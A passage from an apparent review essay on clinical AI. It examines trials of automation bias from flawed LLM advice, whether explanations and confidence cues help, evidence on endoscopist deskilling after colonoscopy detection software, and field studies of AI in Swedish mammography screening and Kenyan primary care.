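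In the first experiment, physicians who liked AI or thought this tool was reliable were no more influenced by the labels than the others. A hospital therefore can't assume that its sceptical doctors are more likely to catch a faulty tool. Learning from outcomes is probably also harder on a ward, where outcomes appear days later and depend on much more than one drug.

### Trials in which AI help raised scores

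Researchers plant errors to look for harm. Others have compared clinicians with and without an LLM whose answers were unaltered, and some of these trials found large benefits.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working through diagnostic cases. In one, the AI gave its opinion first. In another, the AI gave a second opinion after the clinician had answered. In both, the AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. They report accuracy of 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources.

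The suggested remedy for anchoring is to have clinicians commit to their own diagnosis first. It showed no visible advantage in this trial, but a three-point gap in a trial of this size is weak evidence either way.

One possible reason is that the AI was anchored too. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes an analysis of 58 cases that the researchers did after the trial. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but when it answered second it could see the clinician's answer. Its agreement is then weak evidence that the clinician is right, though she may take it as confirmation. Hiding her answer from the AI until it has produced its own would be a simple fix.

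The GPT-4 trial described earlier, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), was much less encouraging. Physicians with the model scored barely higher than those without it, though the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The model alone scored higher than both groups, so the physicians who had it missed most of the help it could have given them.

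So the physicians in that trial seem to have relied on the AI too little, while those in Qazi's relied on it too much. Differences between the models, the cases and the participants' training could explain this. But the same doctors could produce both results if they can't tell good advice from bad and follow some of each. They would miss some of the benefit of a strong model and accept some of the errors of a flawed one. Encouraging them to trust the AI more would help if the model was strong and do harm if it was flawed, and encouraging scepticism would have the opposite effect.

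Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors, so their result doesn't conflict with Qazi's. Clinicians who defer to a model that is usually right will score well on average, but the average won't show how they handle the cases where the model is wrong.

### Whether explanations help

One remedy is to have the AI explain its advice, so that clinicians can see when its reasoning is bad. Several experiments support this idea. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) was 83.8% when they saw explanations and 79.1% when they saw only the AI's conclusions. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, which implies that the explanations helped by reducing false alarms.

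In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists' diagnostic accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 showed no change.

Averages like these can hide a loss in the cases where the AI is wrong. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them according to their performance. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Another version of the paper gives 6.3 and 4.9 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern is the same.

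Based on the first pair of figures, explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 3.4 points. A hospital could reasonably want that gain, but it would be wrong to count the explanations as a safeguard against the tool's errors, because they make those errors harder to catch. If an attack made the tool wrong in most cases, the explanations would lower average accuracy.

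The form of an explanation also affects how much clinicians rely on the advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with three types of explanation or none. Explanations in words led to over-reliance. This is a concern for LLMs, whose explanations are nearly always in words and sound equally fluent whether they are right or wrong.

Explanations can also reduce the time doctors spend checking the AI's advice. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports on an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested local explanations, which point to features of the case, such as an area of the scan. Doctors who saw them were more likely to agree with the AI and took less time to decide. Faster decisions are more efficient if the AI is right, but a hospital that measured only reading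 times could not tell whether its doctors had become more efficient or had stopped looking carefully.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports more encouraging results. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was, helped by relevant explanations, confidence signals and feedback on the system's performance. But in some of them clinicians also relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

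### Warnings and traffic lights

Simply asking doctors to consider how far they trust the AI doesn't seem to be enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who did so were no more accurate than physicians who didn't, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers suggest this was partly because nothing on the screen showed them when their trust was misplaced.

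Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) added such a warning in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time all the physicians saw the flawed advice, but only some also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

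According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light depends on the average confidence rating that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models rate their confidence at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or nearly as large as the 14-point loss in the earlier trial. The researchers tested both cues together, so it is unclear whether a reminder of the model's fallibility would have worked as well without the light.

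No group in the trial saw a misleading light, so the effect of one is unknown. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors without a light correct 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations. With a light, they correct 70% of the errors it flags in red, but only 20% of those it doesn't flag, because they take the absence of red as reassurance. If the light flags 80 of the 100 errors, the doctors correct 60 of them. If it flags only 30, they correct 35, fewer than without it. In this example, the light has to flag more than 40% of the errors to increase the number corrected. Red lights on sound recommendations would also do harm by encouraging doctors to override them.

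The errors in the trial were probably also easier for the light to flag than errors on a ward would be. Because the researchers inserted them, GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that it might never have made. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, and it could well be confident in them. The other two models might disagree, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistake. A fairer test would collect errors that the models made unprompted and measure how many the light flags.

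Another approach changes what clinicians believe about their responsibility. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians in China diagnose ten vignettes, see advice from GPT-5.2 and then decide whether to revise their answers. Groups read different statements about how clinicians and AI developers shared responsibility, and those who read none were right in 59.2% of cases. Accuracy was 59.6% with a statement of full responsibility and 49.6% with one of equal responsibility, a drop that could be due to chance. Accuracy was highest, at 71.7%, with "dynamic" responsibility, which used prompts when the physician and the AI disagreed.

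Prompting physicians when they disagree with the AI is sensible because at least one of the two must be wrong, but it offers no protection when both make the same mistake. The groups had only 24 physicians each. In the dynamic group, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of only 4 points, which looks almost too good. If the researchers calculated that gap for each physician, it is smaller than chance variation alone should produce over ten cases. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it.

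### From vignettes to wards

The loss in these trials depends on how many errors the researchers plant. In both of Qazi's trials, half of the advice in the altered sets was wrong. If a hospital's tool were wrong in 5% of cases, and each error caused the same 28-point loss as in the first trial, the average loss would be 1.4 points, which the hospital would be unlikely to notice.

However, each error might do more harm when errors are rarer, because doctors may check the advice less. The trials may therefore overstate how often doctors receive wrong advice and understate how likely they are to follow it.

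Which errors researchers plant matters as much as how many. Qazi's trials each planted errors in three vignettes, and the students in the trial by Teng and colleagues were about twice as likely to accept some planted answers as others. A different choice of errors could have produced a much larger or smaller loss. Researchers keep the number of cases low for practical reasons. *Do as AI say* used eight so that enough physicians would be willing to finish.

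A physician might check the AI's advice more carefully with a real patient than with a vignette, because a misdiagnosis could cause harm, or less carefully, because other patients are waiting. A vignette also gives her all the findings at once. On a ward she can examine the patient again, but the AI's suggestion may influence which tests she orders, so that she never collects the result that would have contradicted it.

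A physician in these trials also works alone. In a hospital, a pharmacist might question the prescription, a nurse might notice that the patient isn't improving, and a senior doctor might review the case in the morning. They should catch some of the errors the physician misses. They should catch more if they form their own view, since a colleague who reads the same AI summary may make the same mistake.

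Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Over months, doctors might learn which kinds of case a tool handles badly and check those more closely, or they might come to expect it to be right and check everything less. A 75-minute trial can't show which of these happens, or whether doctors who have used the tool every day for months still diagnose as well without it as they did before.

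## Studies of clinicians after the AI is taken away

To find out whether a tool has weakened a clinician's skill, researchers need to measure her unaided work before and after she starts using it. Comparing her results with and without the tool in the same month isn't enough. If she finds adenomas in 30% of patients with CADe and 25% without it, the software may be helping her, or she may have become worse at working alone. Researchers can't tell which without knowing her rate before she used the software.

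Colonoscopy records make it possible to study how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Endoscopy units already track the adenoma detection rate (ADR), pathologists confirm each adenoma under the microscope, and patients of doctors with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Hospitals can also switch off computer-aided detection (CADe) without changing the rest of the procedure. But the ADR depends on the patients as well as the doctor, and much of the argument over the studies below is about whether the patients changed.

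### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed CADe at the end of 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial of CADe in screening, for which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study covers patients who came for a diagnostic colonoscopy, to whom the same switching applied. The endoscopists therefore alternated between days with the software and days without it, and never lost it permanently.

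The main comparison uses only procedures without AI, 795 from the three months or so before installation and 648 from the three months after. It leaves out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before CADe was installed and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds ratio, adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were about 31% lower after the endoscopists had begun using CADe.

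The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after (0.063 per colonoscopy) as before (0.062). They found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes some reassurance from the cancer figures, because cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small polyps. But the numbers are too small to be very reassuring, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a drop of nearly half in the number found.

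### Whether the endoscopists or something else changed

The study had no control group of similar centres that never installed CADe, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter might explain the decline.

The results on days with AI make this problem harder to dismiss. With CADe on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. An earlier randomised trial found that this device raised the ADR by about a fifth, so the rate with CADe should have been about 34% if neither the patients nor the endoscopists had changed. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the endoscopists were searching less carefully. Either change would lower the rate both with and without CADe.

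Budzyń and colleagues favour an effect on the endoscopists as the explanation, and argue that it could lead randomised trials to exaggerate the benefit of CADe. These trials compare CADe with unaided colonoscopy, which may be worse than it used to be if the same endoscopists have been using CADe. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

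Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Rushed or tired endoscopists might have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list.

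That answers the point about tiredness fairly well. The study counts only diagnostic procedures, so their number could double without the endoscopists working any harder, if they had been doing screening colonoscopies before. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the extra patients from the waiting list may have differed from the earlier ones. If they were less likely to have adenomas, the ADR would fall with no change in skill.

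The counts from before installation are also oddly similar across the four centres, at 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures. Budzyń and colleagues describe these as all the eligible diagnostic colonoscopies from the period, but such close counts would be quite a coincidence for centres of different sizes. They look more like the result of a target of 200 per centre, although the paper describes no such target. If there was one, the near doubling is weak evidence about workload, and it matters a lot how each centre picked its 200. Zhou also found it unclear how patients were selected, in particular whether chance alone determined who went without AI after installation.

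The later group was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and included more men. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones, and men have more adenomas than women. The age and sex differences therefore push the ADR in opposite directions, and the adjusted odds ratio accounts for both. The ADR also fell by between 6.7 and 8.1 percentage points in younger women, older women and younger men, but did not clearly fall in older men. Age and sex are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. The reason for the colonoscopy is a bigger concern, because it was unknown for 37% of patients.

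The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female endoscopists the ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. At the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, it fell by 12.1 percentage points. Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk, but Budzyń and colleagues warn that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the overall fall, since the researchers didn't select the endoscopists for their high rates. But because a few people account for so much of the fall, it is hard to predict how other endoscopists would be affected.

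### Lost ability or reduced effort

Even if CADe did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have kept their skills. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may just have changed their habits. They knew when the AI was off because no boxes appeared on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on effort and attention. They suppose that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also argue that skills are unlikely to have drifted much for other reasons, because the endoscopists were so experienced and the period was so short. This is reasonable, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that CADe destroyed their ability to recognise an adenoma in the same few months.

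An endoscopist who misses an adenoma on a day without AI may have stopped searching actively or may no longer recognise flat adenomas. The consequence for the patient is the same, but the remedy differs. An endoscopist who has stopped searching actively might recover after a reminder or a few weeks without the software, while one who no longer recognises flat adenomas needs retraining.

The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel wall while pulling the camera out. Such data would have helped to separate these explanations, because a shorter time on days without AI would have suggested less effort. They cite a laboratory study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when CADe was on. That fits a less active search, but it doesn't show that the habit persists once CADe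 is turned off.

In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably watches for polyps, endoscopists might spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which lesions matter. This could be a sensible trade, but the Polish data show little sign of it. Better exposure of the bowel wall should have helped the endoscopists find more adenomas on the days with AI, but their detection rate on those days was lower than before AI was introduced.

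In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is "genuine". They are much more cautious than many of the people who cite the study as proof of deskilling.

### Full removal in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed the software altogether. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study, so the different results don't come from rival research groups.

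Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics each did a series of colonoscopies before they had CADe, another with it, and a third after the researchers took it away. They did 5,013 colonoscopies in all between November 2021 and June 2025. Before the study, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a pathologist's report. The odds ratios compare the period after CADe was removed with the period before it was introduced.

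| Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after v before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 endoscopists | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

CADe helped the less experienced endoscopists while it was on, but neither group was clearly better or worse after it was taken away. The researchers counted six of the 13 endoscopists as having declined, five as having improved and two as having stayed the same.

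The less experienced group's detection rate was 4.4 points higher after removal than before CADe, yet its odds ratio is almost exactly 1. The two measures differ because the three of the seven endoscopists with the lowest detection rates from the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after removal, so the later average comes mostly from the better detectors. The odds ratio largely removes this distortion by adjusting for differences between endoscopists.

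The detection rate of the four trainees who did many procedures after the AI was removed went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The combined rate of the other three went from 24.7% to 17.9%, but the second figure is based on 10 of 56 patients, far too few to show a decline. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the weakest detectors among the trainees, who might have the most to lose.

Two other things could hide a loss of skill among the less experienced endoscopists. Their procedures after removal took place on average about 17 months later than their procedures before CADe, and they would have kept learning in that time with or without the software. Their later patients were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% instead of 26%), a condition in which the endoscopists found far fewer of these polyps. Both changes in the patients would raise the detection rate. Pedersen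 and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients only where the unadjusted comparison came close to statistical significance. The comparison of before and after didn't, so its odds ratios are unadjusted.

This matters less for the experienced group, whose patients changed less and who had less left to learn. But their results are hard to generalize because CADe didn't help them even when it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software, and report that some found its sound signal especially disturbing. An endoscopist who pays little attention to the boxes has no reason to search less carefully herself, so her steady results after CADe is removed are weak evidence about a colleague who relies on the boxes.

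### Three years of mixed use in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed CADe in half its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it, much as in Poland. The analysis covers 4,712 matched patients, half examined with CADe and half without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

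The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, which in its simplest form is a running total. If the target is an ADR of 25%, each patient in whom the endoscopist finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each patient in whom she doesn't subtracts 0.25. When the total is plotted patient by patient, an endoscopist who finds adenomas in exactly 25% of patients has a level line, and one who does better has a rising line. The slope shows how far her detection rate is from the target, so someone who slipped from 40% to 30% would still have a rising line, but a less steep one.

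Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe was introduced had accelerating curves for procedures done without it. Okumura and colleagues interpret this to mean that these endoscopists maintained a higher ADR. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. The result for the high detectors is a little more impressive than it looks, because regression to the mean should have lowered their rates.

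An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), overstates the result by calling the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe doesn't deskill endoscopists. The study had no group that went without CADe for the three years, so the high detectors might have improved just as much, or more, without it. The editorial does note that the study covered one centre and that some of the researchers had helped to develop CADe systems. But it wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone in that study was experienced.

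### The dispute over serious lesions

The Japanese data also started an argument about whether CADe makes endoscopists miss the most serious lesions. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists found more large adenomas and more high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) without CADe than with it. They also found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without it. Henry and East suggest that the boxes distract endoscopists with trivial lesions.

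In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group reports that high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers 1.8% and 0.7%. The group answers that the numbers were small and that the detection rate for all advanced growths together didn't differ significantly (4.7% and 4.1%). It adds that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so software that mainly helps with small lesions would have made little difference to finding them. It thinks the two sets of patients probably differed in some way that the matching didn't account for.

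A simpler problem is that the published 4.6% can't be a share of patients. The reply reports 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, which would be 3.4% and 3.1% of two groups of 2,356 patients each. The published percentages do make sense as shares of all the lesions found. If endoscopists with CADe found many more small lesions, high-grade adenomas would make up a smaller share of the total even if nobody missed any.

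The gap in high-grade adenomas almost disappears when they are counted per patient. The gap in cancers, 31 without CADe and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3 times in 100. But Henry and East picked it out after seeing the results for several types of lesion, which makes a chance finding more likely. It is worth testing in a randomised trial, where the two groups should have about the same number of cancers to find.

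The reply also suggests that endoscopists did well without CADe because they had learned from using it. This could explain why their unaided detection didn't decline over the years, but not why they found more cancers without CADe than with it, because they would have applied what they had learned in both cases.

### How far the results conflict

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the Polish study found a loss and theirs did not. The Polish endoscopists were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. A loss of attention might fade once the software is gone. This fits the idea that the Polish endoscopists changed their habits but kept their ability. However, the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without CADe and showed no decline, so alternation can't be the whole explanation.

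Researchers could test this with data like Norway's by looking at the first few dozen procedures after the AI was removed. The experienced endoscopists each did between 47 and 260 colonoscopies after the removal, so a brief dip at the start could easily disappear in the average.

If the effect is real but brief, the Polish study is the better guide to what happens when the software fails, because a patient who comes in on the morning of an outage is seen by an endoscopist who was using CADe the day before. However, the Polish endoscopists worked without CADe on many days, which gave them regular practice, so an endoscopist who uses it every day might do worse in an outage.

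The choice of outcome may also explain part of the difference. The ADR includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which CADe helps most with. An endoscopist who had stopped noticing tiny adenomas would have a lower ADR but would still find larger polyps at the same rate, so both studies could be right. The steady number of advanced adenomas found in Poland fits this explanation.

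It is unclear whether such a loss would matter. Henry and East point out that nobody knows how much patients benefit when a doctor finds more tiny adenomas. In their view, the ADR predicts later cancers probably because it reflects how thoroughly the doctor inspects the bowel. If so, a fall in the ADR without AI is worrying mainly as a sign of careless inspection, and the missed tiny adenomas may matter less.

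The statistics also conflict less than the headlines. For Norway's experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that is anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, which would be about 7 points here. But the Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so a true fall of 3 or 4 points would be compatible with both studies, setting aside their different outcomes. "No deskilling was observed" accurately describes the Norwegian result, but the study did not rule out a loss that a hospital would care about.

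How much a hospital should care about a loss of 3 or 4 points depends on how much CADe improves detection when it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the ADR by 8.1 points. At that rate, a department whose software is down one day in twenty would still have a much higher ADR overall than without CADe, even if its endoscopists did 4 points worse on that day. But in the Polish data, detection with CADe on was also lower than before the centres installed it, which suggests a much worse trade-off. Whether CADe still improves detection after endoscopists have got used to it may therefore be a more important uncertainty than how they perform on the rare day without it.

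A better study would randomise endoscopists instead of patients. Half would get CADe and half would carry on without it, and everyone would do some unaided procedures at the start and every few months afterwards. The group without CADe would show how much detection changes for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients or more practice. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists work with and without AI in random order. These would also help, but any lasting loss of skill could carry over into the period without AI and make the comparison misleading.

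### Trainees and other kinds of work

The one direct comparison here suggests the opposite of never-skilling, the worry that trainees who learn with AI will never acquire the skill themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six endoscopists in Poland, three trained with CADe and three without it. All six had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study examined the first 1,000 procedures each endoscopist performed without AI after training.

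The endoscopists who had trained with CADe had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although that figure was missing for 38% of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught these endoscopists to look more carefully. Their explanation is the opposite of the theory that leaving the search to software makes people search less, but it could be right. When a box appears over something a trainee has just looked past, she gets immediate feedback. In an unassisted colonoscopy, she would get that feedback only if her supervisor spotted what she had missed.

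The evidence for this is much weaker than the figure of 6,000 procedures suggests, because the comparison is between only six endoscopists, three trained with CADe and three without. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups could just reflect differences between individuals. Even if all three CADe-trained endoscopists had done better than the other three, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The endoscopists also weren't randomly assigned to their training.

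A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Computer-aided detection (CADe) raised adenoma detection while it was on, but this doesn't show how well the trainees could detect adenomas without it. The meta-analysis identifies unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

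All these studies concern one visual task. Budzyń and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study in any field of medicine to suggest that exposure to AI might harm outcomes that matter to patients. But the literature search they report required the word "endoscopists", so it would have missed most comparable work in radiology or pathology. The search therefore only weakly supports a claim about medicine in general.

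The colonoscopy results may not carry over to radiology or pathology. An endoscopist searches a moving picture in real time and can't go back once the camera is out, so a brief lapse of attention can mean a missed polyp. A radiologist or pathologist can look at the same image again. This also makes a fair test easier, because researchers can show images from the same patients to clinicians who have used AI for a year and to clinicians who haven't.

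Deskilling is harder to measure in doctors who use an LLM to think through a diagnosis. Hospitals keep no equivalent of the ADR for diagnostic reasoning, so a study can't start from old records. Researchers would have to have doctors work through a set of cases alone before the hospital introduces the model, and a comparable set alone some months later. Where doctors already use such models every day, it is too late to collect the first set of results, and the best option is probably to compare them with similar doctors who have used the models little or not at all.

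## Field studies and surveys of AI tools in daily use

To weigh any loss of clinicians' skill against the tool's benefits, researchers have to study ordinary care, where the patients are real and the AI's mistakes weren't planted by researchers.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested software that marks suspicious findings and gives each mammogram a risk score, which determines whether one or two radiologists read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening in 2021 and 2022.

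The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise this rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

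The stronger result is that interval cancers didn't clearly rise even though radiologists did 44% less reading. If standard screening takes two human readings per woman, about 88% of the women in the AI group had only one, and the software seems to have made up for the missing second reading.

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening than those without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI.

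The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the 76 extra cancers would all have come to light within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Finding cancers early may save lives, but some of these might never have caused harm, and those women had treatment they didn't need. The interval cancers show some sign of a real benefit, since fewer were invasive with AI (75 compared with 89) and fewer were large (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

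MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so it provides little evidence of how carefully radiologists checked the AI. Radiologists might have looked less closely at mammograms with few marks, but the results would show this only if it made them miss more cancers than the software helped them find. The researchers also randomised women, not radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of unaided skill would have affected both, and the comparison would not have shown it.

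Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. These regions will have no control group, and interval cancers take up to two years to appear, so a region would find out late if its radiologists gradually became less careful.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they type. It returns a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave her plan unchanged. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed.

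Penda has taken part in two large studies of the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed a rollout in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later randomised trial that followed what happened to patients.

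| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinics / clinicians | 15 / 106 | 16 / 103 |
| Size | 39,579 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with AI | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2%, compared with 2.0% without AI; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
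| OpenAI's part | Funded the study and helped analyse and report it | Gave Penda computing credits and technical advice; no role in the trial |

The number of visits in the rollout is the sum of the two groups, since the abstract's figure of 39,849 doesn't match them.

The rollout's results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. But seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which also selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of the notes. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the AI, which limits bias, but they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

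A bigger concern is that the physicians judged patients' care from the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. By the end, clinicians who had the tool were writing a median of about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those who didn't. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

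The randomised trial dealt with this problem by counting treatment failures, such as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Failures were slightly more common with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. Adjusting for this is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment needs confirming. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

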